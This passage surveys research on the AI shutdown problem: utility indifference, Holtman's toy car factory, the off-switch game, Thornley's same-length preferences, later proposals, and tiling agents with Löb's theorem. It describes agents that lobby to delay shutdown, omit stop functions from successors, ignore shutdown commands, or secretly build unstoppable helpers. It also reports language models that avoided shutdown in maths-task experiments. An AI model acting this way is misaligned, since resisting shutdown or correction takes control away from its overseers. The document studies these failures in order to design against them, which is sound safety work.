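The fourth requirement fails more directly. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. It can include a stop function, which causes a slight delay, or leave it out. If it leaves the function out and somebody presses the button, the machines keep running, which is a disaster under U_S.

| Software | N(a) | S(a) | f(a) | Score if nobody presses | Score if somebody does |
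|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stop function | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Without stop function | 100 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 100 | 100 |

The agent loses a million points in the disaster, but f restores all of them, so the agent leaves out the stop function to save a single point. Theorem 6 shows that, in general, the agent prefers any gain in N, however small, to any improvement in S, however large. It also won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to preserve its own shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its code.

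Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with a similar argument against Armstrong's first version and with the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Because f contains −S(a), anything that makes a shutdown go worse also raises the compensation. Armstrong acknowledged his agent would sacrifice anything it might value in the future for a tiny gain now. He called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", since indifference requires it, but granted it might still be undesirable. He also wrote that the agent might dismantle the button for raw materials, so designers would need to combine indifference with more active measures.

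Indifference requires the agent to leave the stop function out of its successor, and so does the fifth requirement on a strict reading. A true U_N maximiser would leave the function out to gain one point. If "otherwise maximise U_N" means that the agent must act exactly like a U_N maximiser until somebody presses the button, the agent must leave it out too. Requirements 4 and 5 therefore conflict whenever a safe successor yields even slightly less U_N than an unsafe one. Soares and colleagues noticed this tension and asked how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. The effort should have a limit, because otherwise the agent could use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

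The word "otherwise" seems to have been mistranslated. In ordinary English it lets the first four requirements take priority, but the formal version doesn't allow them to reduce U_N at all before the button is pressed. No choice of f can fix this, since any f that produces a perfect U_N maximiser also makes it careless about successors. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a construction that meets every requirement except the one about successors, which it handles through an extension. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements across a class of environments in which the agent can also tamper with its own rewards.

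### Holtman's car factory

Koen Holtman, a researcher in Eindhoven who had worked in safety engineering, took up the problem in 2019. In the revised version of that work, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020), he states that his agent satisfies all five requirements and a sixth that he added. He developed the proofs alongside a simulator that computes what a perfectly informed agent would do in a small artificial world.

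In his main example the agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. A petrol car is worth 2 points before the people press a button and −2 afterwards, and an electric car is always worth 1. In each step the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and use the leftover resources to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, the people press the button after the sixth step. A parameter called *lobbying power* sets the number of steps by which one lobbying action moves the press.

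Building petrol cars earns 20 points a step, lobbying earns 18, and building electric ones after the button press earns 10. Lobbying therefore loses 2 points a step, while each step of delay gains 10. In the simulations, the uncorrected agent lobbies to delay the press even when its lobbying power is only 0.1, and with enough power it makes sure the press never happens.

Holtman's correction works much like f, but the agent computes it from the state of the world at the moment of the press:

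f_c = (what the old goal could still earn from here) − (what the new goal can earn from here).

This fixes the bad bet on the coin. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent can earn nothing more under the old goal, so if it built the arm, it gets compensation of 0 instead of 10. Building the arm is now worth 5, the same as watching. In the factory, the corrected agent builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for nineteen at every lobbying power Holtman shows, up to 5.

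The correction also removes part of the problem with successors. If the agent rewrote the part of its reward function that applies after a press, the second term of f_c would still subtract what an unaltered agent would have earned, so the altered agent would fall short and nothing would make up the difference. Holtman proves that an agent that expects some chance of a press therefore has an incentive to protect its shutdown goal. He argues that the 2015 result came partly from a model in which the agent's utility function was outside the world, where nothing could change it.

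Holtman's agent still neglects the equipment it will need after a press. In one simulation, a physical process will wreck the electric production line at step 10. The agent could prevent this by giving up one petrol car, but it doesn't, and it builds nothing once the line breaks. Holtman's sixth requirement is that the agent must maintain the sensors and actuators needed for at least minimally successful shutdown behaviour. To meet it, he subtracts 10,000 points whenever the agent could no longer earn at least 5 points under the new goal.

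That is a penalty term, the kind of fix that Soares and colleagues had ruled out. It is better than a list of forbidden acts because it depends on the agent's own estimate of how well shutdown would go. But Holtman also suggests penalties for entering a "safety zone" around the agent's computer, and accepts that the agent might find loopholes in the zone's definition. He follows the usual practice in safety engineering of combining several imperfect layers, each of which reduces the risk. Someone who insists that an agent must never look for loopholes would reject this approach even if it worked.

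### What the proofs assume

Holtman formally proves only the first and fifth requirements. After a press the agent acts on its shutdown goal, and before a press it acts on its normal goal (with the penalty included). For the other requirements he relies mostly on argument, supported by simulations and by the proof about the shutdown goal. Because the agent is merely indifferent to the button, an arm that takes no extra effort to build is still a problem. In a variant of the coin example, one action both builds the arm and takes a bet that doubles production if it wins and stops it if it loses. An agent with a 2015-style correction takes this bet even with only a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent takes it only if the chance of winning is at least 50%, but the arm then presses the button whenever the bet loses, which violates the third requirement. He concludes that designers must make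 the button hard for the agent to reach, for example by having a remote centre send encrypted permission messages and treating silence as a press.

For the requirement on other agents, he shows that his agent prefers a second petrol car line that it can stop over one that it cannot. This result does not extend to a line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown goal counts finished cars. In that case, he expects capable agents will generally want to keep control of their helpers, since their own plans may change. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about agents in general, and his design does not guarantee it.

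The proofs also require that the agent always act to keep its reward function intact, and that neither the rewards nor the physical world depend on which function the agent currently has installed. Holtman tested the first condition with a magical cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. With a further penalty of 10,000 points for changing the reward function, it takes about 5,000 cars to persuade the agent, but a penalty that large could also make it devote a lot of resources to protection against giant meteorites.

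Without the third condition, the agent can build a device that detects the shutdown goal inside its own computer and sabotages electric production whenever it finds it. The agent never actually runs on the pure shutdown goal, so the sabotage happens only in the calculation of f_c, where it lowers the second term. Because that term is subtracted, lowering it raises the agent's compensation. Holtman found this problem because he could not complete the proof without the condition. He then designed a second correction that does not need it.

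### Lobbying returns

A few months later, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaced the button with a terminal through which people can upload a new reward function. In the car factory example, the new agent never lobbies. Holtman proved two properties of this agent. Until an update arrives, it acts exactly as if its current reward function would never change. It is also indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the terminal, provided that those signals affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

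He then made the people in the factory's world slightly more realistic. If they upload the new goal and the agent keeps building petrol cars, they conclude that something has broken, and after three steps they attack the factory and destroy its petrol equipment. Lobbying can postpone the attack. In this second toy world, the agent lobbies to delay the update at powers from 0.4 to 0.8, but does not lobby at powers from 0 to 0.3 or at 1.0 and above.

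This happens even though both proven properties still hold, and it follows from the first one. The agent plans as if it were going to build petrol cars forever. An agent with that plan would ignore the update and provoke an attack, so it has a reason to put off the update. The real agent switches to electric cars as soon as the update arrives, so the attack that motivates its lobbying occurs only in its calculation of the compensation.

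The upper limit probably exists because, with a power of at least 1, each lobbying step postpones the attack by a full step or more, so the imagined agent can wait until after the update and still hold off the attack for as long as it likes. Holtman finds it encouraging that the incentive disappears in more powerful agents. But this is a single artificial world, and a real agent could easily have an amount of influence at which the incentive remains. He writes that it is unclear whether designers can ever remove the remaining incentive in all real cases.

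Holtman's formula again mistranslates the second requirement. It specifies indifference to whoever controls the signal, and the agent has that. But people who ask for an agent that does not resist correction also mean that it should not lobby against the correction for some other reason.

### The exchange with Alex Turner

In 2021 the alignment researcher Alex Turner criticised the first paper in an online discussion with Holtman. Turner had read about six of its pages and said he was mainly judging the abstract, where Holtman promised a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced" agents. Turner took this as a claim about how real machines would behave. He thought Holtman had instead proved "a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behavior in certain situations", and should have said so. Yudkowsky, who had not read the paper, said he would be very surprised if Holtman had achieved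 what he claimed in the abstract.

Holtman replied that Turner's description was broadly correct and asked why anyone had expected something else. He said that mathematical papers routinely use an ordinary word for a formal property, and that his abstract limited the result to "non-hostile universes". He suspected his critics of a utopian wish for proofs that leave no risk under any circumstances, which nobody can provide. He could offer a lower risk of failure instead. Turner answered that he was not disputing the paper's contributions, but that the abstract still did not read like an ordinary mathematical claim.

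Holtman had a point about the standard of proof. Turner had written that if the claim were true, the method would "guarantee" that even AIXI would not get in people's way. His objection was mistaken to the extent that it demanded certainty in every possible world, because no design could meet that standard. But his main complaint did not depend on certainty. Turner thought the formal property did not match the ordinary meaning of its name. He gave no example of an agent that had the property and still resisted correction, but Holtman had published one the year before, in the second toy world.

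Turner also questioned Holtman's assumption that the agent's model of the world contains a clear event called "button pressed". Turner asked how a machine like AIXI, which receives only a 0 or a 1 from its off-switch, could distinguish people pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman answered that it doesn't have to, because any press stops the agent, and he would rather put up with an occasional accidental shutdown than rely on a system that must recognise people in every emergency. That is a good reply for a simple switch, but it doesn't help with goals that refer to anything more complicated than a signal on a wire, and the simulated factory assumes that the agent can count cars correctly.

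Turner's last objection was that a requirement was missing. He called indifference necessary but not sufficient, because he wanted an agent that defers to people out of recognition that its own motives may be flawed. A reader commenting on Arbital's article made the same complaint, that indifference treats symptoms and ignores the intellectual humility that was supposed to motivate the research. Soares and colleagues had also written in 2015 that they ideally wanted a system that understands it may be flawed, but that they were not even close to formalising this. Turner and Holtman both said they did not know how to begin formalising it.

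## Later shutdown proposals and the requirements they rewrote

Utility indifference and Holtman's corrections both adjust a goal that may be wrong so that the agent tolerates a shutdown button. Most later researchers stopped trying to satisfy the 2015 list of requirements as written. Some changed the model of the agent, and others shortened the list or ranked its items.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changes the agent's objective. The robot tries to maximise a particular human's utility without being sure what she values, and it treats her use of the off switch as evidence about her values.

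The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to her. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose she knows U and always chooses what is better for her. She then allows the action if U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so waiting gives her the larger of U and 0. The robot doesn't know U, so it values waiting at E[max(U, 0)], acting at E[U] and switching off at 0. Waiting is never worse than the other two options, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0.

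If U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot would lose 4 points by disabling the switch. This is better than indifference because the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9.

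People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e in the first case, which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. For the robot that is 99% sure, e has to be below 0.01. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot waits only if she is less likely to make a mistake than its plan is to be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

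Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C),

where π′ measures how strongly her permission responds to U, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she presses the switch at random, the first term is zero and the robot has no reason to wait. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for several models of imperfect rationality: a robot facing such a human leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

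In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable to its customers when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it less valuable, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The game also covers less than the 2015 list. A press turns the robot off, so the rules of the game guarantee the first requirement and nobody has to prove it. The game doesn't include successors.

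### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the programmers have made a mistake. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's version of the game, the human gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them.

A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe action is always worth 1. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she orders. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she would be better off not using the robot.

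The faulty robot ignores her shutdown command because it expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down. It is still uncertain about what she wants, but none of the possibilities it considers gives it a reason to stop. Carey then tries a series of repairs and notes which of the 2015 requirements each one breaks.

| Design | What happens | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|
| The robot may ignore the shutdown command | The faulty robot ignores it | Shut down when told to |
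| Hard-wired to obey the command | The faulty robot shuts down | None |
| Hard-wired, but it can avoid the place where the command works | The faulty robot avoids that place | Don't prevent a press; build only obedient successors |
| The same, plus a large reward for shutting down | Even a working robot shuts down without doing anything useful | Don't cause a press |
| The same, but shutting down earns what carrying on would, and avoidance costs a little | The faulty robot shuts down | None |
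| As in the previous row, but avoidance earns a little | The faulty robot avoids that place | Don't prevent a press; build only obedient successors |

The successful hard-wired design is worth 0.9 to the human, who orders the safe action and tells the robot to shut down if it disobeys. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one. The last two rows use a simple form of utility indifference, and the outcome there depends on a trivial detail, such as whether the robot can find a use for the button's parts.

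A trial period would not catch every error either. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed that a robot obey for a while, check whether its model predicts the human's orders, and defer permanently if it doesn't. Carey imagines a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and, left to itself, always performs the bad one. During the trial, the human keeps ordering the good action and the robot predicts every order correctly, so it passes and then performs the bad action forever.

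None of this refutes the theorem about the off-switch game. The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human are sound, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had explicitly left the problem of model errors to future work. But the assumption is clearly unrealistic, because people need an off switch most when the robot's design has gone wrong, and the proof doesn't apply in that case.

Carey turned his complaint into a requirement that a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, be able to override the robot. The robot should have no incentive to remove this module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the rest of its code contains serious mistakes. He thought this was feasible within the same framework, but he didn't supply a design.

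### Three theorems about the button

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) reduced the list to three requirements. An agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He dropped the requirement about successors and replaced the 2015 requirement that the agent maximise a given function with one for competence, so an agent can now give up a little of its goal for safety. Even this shorter list is hard to satisfy.

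His first theorem extends the 2015 result about fixed shutdown scores to agents that need not be expected utility maximisers. An agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be off will try to get it pressed. Most of the theorem's six conditions are mild, such as that the agent thinks one step ahead and prefers a better chance of a better outcome.

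The condition that looks easiest to drop is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Designers could train it to dislike tampering, but Thornley worries that the training might miss some ways of tampering, as Soares and colleagues worried that penalties might. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent from taking an unusually good opportunity to tamper.

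So the agent must have no preference about the button, and the second theorem shows how rarely that happens. It assumes that preferences are *complete*, meaning that the agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts for a given length of life. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a long life with 3 to that short life, and that short life to a long life with 1. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life. This means the agent is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs, and in at least 30 it has a preference about when it shuts down.

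According to the third theorem, a patient agent will also give something up to get the outcome it prefers. If it would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it may give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. This assumes it is indifferent between shutting down and staying on for a step without finding anything. A more patient agent will give up more, and people generally want patient agents because long projects need them.

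These results don't apply to utility indifference because it violates another condition, that a preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. Thornley thought giving up completeness was more promising.

### Agents that ignore how long they will run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent. Such an agent can strongly prefer one ten-step life to another, but it has no preference between any ten-step life and any eleven-step life, however good or bad either is.

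He compares this to choosing ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and either plain mint or mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No single numerical scale can represent these preferences, because pistachio's score would have to equal both mint's score and the higher score of mint with chips. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. To train this randomness, designers lower the agent's reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices.

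He answers the objection that an agent like this would resist shutdown half the time by arguing that a competent agent never considers any length of life impossible. Whatever it does, every length keeps some probability, so it is choosing between gambles over the same lengths, which it can compare. Since it doesn't care which length it gets, it shouldn't give up anything to change their probabilities, just as a customer who likes all flavours equally would not bribe an ice cream seller to rig a prize wheel.

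His main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer life more likely.

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. The new agent compares the choices separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both columns, so it allows shutdown. Thornley proves that the agent does this whenever resisting is *costly*, meaning that some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for every length and better for one. The proof doesn't require the agent to have good goals.

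A common worry about incomplete preferences is that others can exploit them. Our ice cream customer could swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. An agent that noticed this risk might decide to complete its preferences. Or it could plan to refuse the second swap and stick to that plan. Some philosophers consider sticking to such a plan irrational, but Thornley replies that an engineer only needs it to be possible.

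### Outcomes that almost never happen

The more serious objection is that the agent compares its choices for every length of life, even those with a probability of one in a billion. In the full version of the theory, which is meant to make the agent useful, it adds up its utility for each length and ignores the probabilities. Suppose one plan earns its user $1 straight away and another earns $3 a step later. The first plan scores 1 + 1 = 2 over the two possible lengths and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3. The agent picks the second plan even if it is 99% certain that people will shut it down before the $3 arrives. Designers can give the lengths different weights in training, but the agent does not adjust those weights to the odds.

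This can also undermine the safety guarantee. Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt suggested to Thornley that an agent might treat its own survival as evidence. If it resisted and was still running, it might conclude that it was powerful and could make 10 paperclips in the second step instead of the 2 it had expected. Resisting is then better in the late column and worse in the early one, so it no longer counts as costly, and the theorem about shutdown doesn't apply. With equal weights, the full version favours resistance, because 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 3.

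Thornley replies that surviving after allowing shutdown would be good news too, since it suggests people will let the agent carry on, and he expects this effect to be stronger. He adds that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even better evidence of power than surviving after a determined one, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In his example, this raises its chance of a longer life from 10% to 10.01%. People can also make resistance less attractive, for instance by refusing to trade with agents that try it.

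The point about feeble attempts holds only if resistance that takes little effort is also ineffective, which may not be true of software that can copy itself in seconds. In an online exchange, a critic added that an agent will never encounter such unlikely cases in training, so nobody knows how it will judge them. Thornley answered that training would penalise giving something up to shift the probabilities, and that the agent would probably learn this as a rule of thumb. He agreed that it was unclear how often the unlikely cases would turn out favourably. The objection therefore holds if the proof is meant as a guarantee. It does less damage to the proposal Thornley presents, which is a third line of defence in case attempts to give agents good goals and attempts to make them dislike resisting both fail.

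The same critic again raised the missing requirement about successors. An agent could secretly build a second agent with no off switch. People who knew about the second agent would fight it, so secrecy helps even if nobody shuts down the first. The theorem therefore doesn't rule this out. Thornley expects that an agent wanting help would usually copy itself, and that the copies would be as unconcerned about shutdown as the original. The design doesn't guarantee this, just as Holtman's design didn't guarantee his similar claim about helpers.

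### Agents that want to be off, and agents with ranked goals

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson deliberately break the rule against causing a shutdown. Their agent's only final goal is to be off, and people get useful work from it by making shutdown depend on doing the work. If the agent becomes able to shut itself down without permission, it does so, which also warns its makers about what it can do. The old worry is that such an agent might threaten or provoke people into pressing the button. Carey's robot with the large shutdown reward fails in a milder way, by stopping before it has done anything useful. The designers therefore have to keep the switch out of the agent's reach, which gets harder as the agent becomes more capable.

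Aran Nayebi kept more of the 2015 list but ranked its parts. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, he splits the agent's utility into five separate scores, called "heads". In order of priority, they reward deferring to people, keeping the switch available, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower-priority head can make up for a loss on a higher-priority one. For example, if the smallest possible breach of deference costs 0.1 and the other heads together can add at most 4, deference needs a weight of more than 40.

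Nayebi proves that this agent behaves corrigibly in a single round of an off-switch game in which the human sees only part of the situation. A second theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents. It bounds the probability of a safety violation, allowing for small errors in the learned heads and in the agent's planning. He also shows that no general procedure can decide whether a hacked agent will ever violate corrigibility, although a check is possible over a limited period.

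The second theorem handles small errors, which the original off-switch theorem did not, but Carey's sign error is not small. A deference head with the wrong sign would give top priority to disobedience, and its large weight would make the problem worse.

### Thorstad's shorter list

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad shortens the list of requirements again. He still requires competence, but an agent needs to accept shutdown requests only in specified circumstances. He focuses on those in which it would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. He also allows the agent to encourage people to shut it down.

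Thorstad thinks the first theorem about the shutdown button overlooks what the agent can learn from a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would normally prefer to keep running may take an urgent request to stop as a sign that carrying on would be disastrous. If it cares about people's wishes, it will also not be indifferent to tampering with the button after they ask it to stop. Anyone who expects a catastrophe must therefore argue that the agent will be badly confused about human preferences or will hardly care about them.

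This demand is fair, but it relies on the same assumption as the off-switch game. Carey's faulty robot is confused in this way even though it receives the order correctly. Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that such agents are likely, but a designer of emergency equipment might still want it to work when they do appear.

His other complaint is about performance. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose at random between lives of different lengths. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button to get more time. An agent's *usefulness* was the number of coins it collected divided by the most it could have collected in a life of that length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both usefulness and randomness.

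Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life and 100 in a long one. An agent that chooses the length at random, with equal odds, and then plays perfectly collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Both get a perfect score for usefulness. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the long life can make the loss as large as we like, though with two equally likely lengths it never exceeds half of the long life's coins. The formula mistranslates the requirement that the agent be useful, because it is weaker than what "useful" means. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues knew about this gap.

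He also compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered an objection of this kind. The tax dodger makes a mistake because he prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. The agent has no such preference between a short life and a long one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards, and the charge of irrationality is mistaken. But the agent's user may well care about the 49.5 missing coins.

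Whether such training is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how often agents would resist shutdown without it. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions caused much of the problem, and he doesn't want to draw strong conclusions from a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake. The results weaken the case for a remedy with serious drawbacks in models like these, but they provide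 little evidence about how an agent with a serious error in its goals would behave.

The table compares what each of these proposals asks for.

| Who | Shutting down | Causing a shutdown | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Whenever somebody presses the button | No incentive to | Maximise the normal utility function |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Leave the switch to a sufficiently rational human | No incentive for the robot to switch itself off | Maximise the human's utility |
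| Carey | Obey even if other code is faulty | Keeps the 2015 rule | Be worth using despite possible errors |
| Thornley | Whenever somebody presses the button | Must not try to | Pursue goals competently |
| Goldstein and Robinson | The agent's only final goal | Allowed | A means of getting shut down |
| Nayebi | Deference first, access to the switch second | No separate head | The task comes last |
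| Thorstad | On request, in specified circumstances | Allowed | Pursue goals competently |

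## Agents that trust their successors: a technical solution its authors set aside

Most of the shutdown designs could not guarantee that an agent's successors would behave. A more basic problem is whether an agent can ever have good grounds to trust a successor as capable as itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called an agent *tiling* if it will approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which approve others in turn, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They presented two ways to build such agents but recommended neither for real use.

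### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of deduction that includes ordinary arithmetic. An action is *safe* if it leads to the agent's goal or changes nothing, and the agent may act only after proving in T that the action is safe.

Suppose this agent, the parent, considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory, T. The parent can read the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves it safe. To approve the successor, the parent must also infer "the action is safe" from "T proves the action is safe". Anyone who relies on T would make that inference without thinking.

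The parent could avoid the step by predicting the successor's exact actions and proving for itself that each one is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out with the *Vingean principle*, under which a parent must not need to make such predictions. If the parent can foresee every action, the successor is hardly any smarter. So the parent needs the step in general form, for actions it has never considered.

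### Löb's theorem

Here □P means "T proves P". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. The proof uses a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", written L ↔ (□L → P). Any theory with enough arithmetic contains such self-referential sentences.

1. L and □L together imply P, by the definition of L. So if T proves both of them, it proves P.
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L, because it can check the proof. With step 1, this gives □L → □P.
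3. By assumption □P → P, so □L → P.
4. L is equivalent to exactly that statement, so T has now proved L.
5. T can check this proof too, which gives □L, and step 3 then gives P.

If P is "0 = 1", □P → P means that T is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If P is "this action is safe", the parent can prove □P → P only for actions that T already proves safe. If designers add □P → P as an axiom for every statement P, T proves everything, including that every action is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

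### Two ways round that fail

The parent could give its successor a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T with the extra axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 add the same axiom about T+1, and so on. An agent that uses T+3 can approve a successor that uses T+2, which can approve one that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. The agent that uses T can't approve any successor. Starting from a higher number only postpones the end, and infinite numbers don't help, because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that extend counting past infinity) stops after finitely many steps.

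Each generation would also be worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to a fixed rule, and every strategy eventually wins. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this for hydras of height 1, height 2, or any other given height. It can even prove that it has a proof for each height, but it cannot prove that every strategy wins against every hydra. Arithmetic+1 can, because it has the axiom that all those separate proofs are correct.

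A second attempt changes the rule for acting. An action is *acceptable* if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. This definition was meant to make every chain of proofs about proofs end in a proof of safety, but it doesn't. T can prove from the definition that if T proves an action acceptable, then the action is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that the action is acceptable. This holds for any action, so the agent will build any successor. The agent tiles, but its rule is as degenerate as the voting rule that copies voter 1.

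### Four desiderata

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore asked for more than a repeating pattern:

- Indefinitely tiling trust: an agent can approve a successor that uses equally strong mathematics, and so can every later generation.
- Reflectively coherent quantified belief: an agent that knows it would accept a statement about each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on also accepts the statement about all numbers.
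- Reflective trust: an agent trusts its own reasoning, and not only the reasoning of its successors.
- Naturalistic trust: an agent treats itself as part of the world, and trusts a reasoner for the kind of reason that would justify trusting a pocket calculator, namely that it works in a way that gives right answers.

Ordinary arithmetic fails the second of these on the hydras.

### A tower of theories

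Herreshoff's construction replaces T with an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, all at least as strong as T. In the simplest version, each theory *trusts* the next one, meaning it has the axiom that whatever the next one proves is true, and none trusts itself.

This version is inconsistent. Raising every index in a T₀ proof by one gives a T₁ proof. T₀ can prove that this always works, so it proves that every theorem of T₀ is a theorem of T₁. Since T₀ also proves that T₁ is sound, it proves its own soundness, which by Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent.

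The repair is to put a guard in front of each axiom of trust. Let ψ(n) be the formula "the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF". ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics, and it is much stronger than T if T is ordinary arithmetic. (A number can encode a proof just as it can encode a text file.) The axiom of theory Tₙ becomes, for every statement φ,

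ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

For any particular n, T can prove ψ(n) by a finite calculation that decodes n and checks that it is not a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Each theory can therefore remove its own guard and trust the next theory. But "ψ(n) holds for all n" means that ZF is consistent, and T cannot prove this because ZF proves everything T does and cannot prove its own consistency. The argument that raised every index by one now requires every guard in the sequence to hold, so T₀ can no longer complete it.

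The remaining step is to show that T₀ contains no other contradiction. Suppose it does. The proof of that contradiction must contain a first false line. That line can't come from T, whose axioms are true, so it comes from the axiom of trust. The axiom is false only if ψ(0) is true and T₁ proves something false. The proof in T₁ then also has a first false line, so ψ(1) is true and T₂ proves something false. Repeating the argument shows that ψ(n) is true for every n, so ZF is consistent.

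This whole argument can be formalized in a theory T⁺, which is T plus the means to express truth in T. If T₀ were inconsistent, T⁺ would prove that it was, and therefore that ZF is consistent. T⁺ is too weak to prove that ZF is consistent, for the same reason T is. So T₀ is consistent, provided ZF is.

The tower meets the first requirement because every theory in it can trust an equally strong successor, indefinitely. The hydra example shows how it meets the second. T₀ can prove that, for each height, T₁ has a proof that every hydra of that height dies. Because T₀ trusts T₁, it can then prove that all hydras die.

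### A false belief about set theory

The old argument still works in T₀ as a hypothetical. If ψ(n) held for every n, the index-raising would work and a contradiction would follow. T₀ therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, or in other words that ZF is inconsistent. Although the guard never fails, an agent that reasons in T₀ believes that it will fail for some later generation and that the agent's line of successors will end there.

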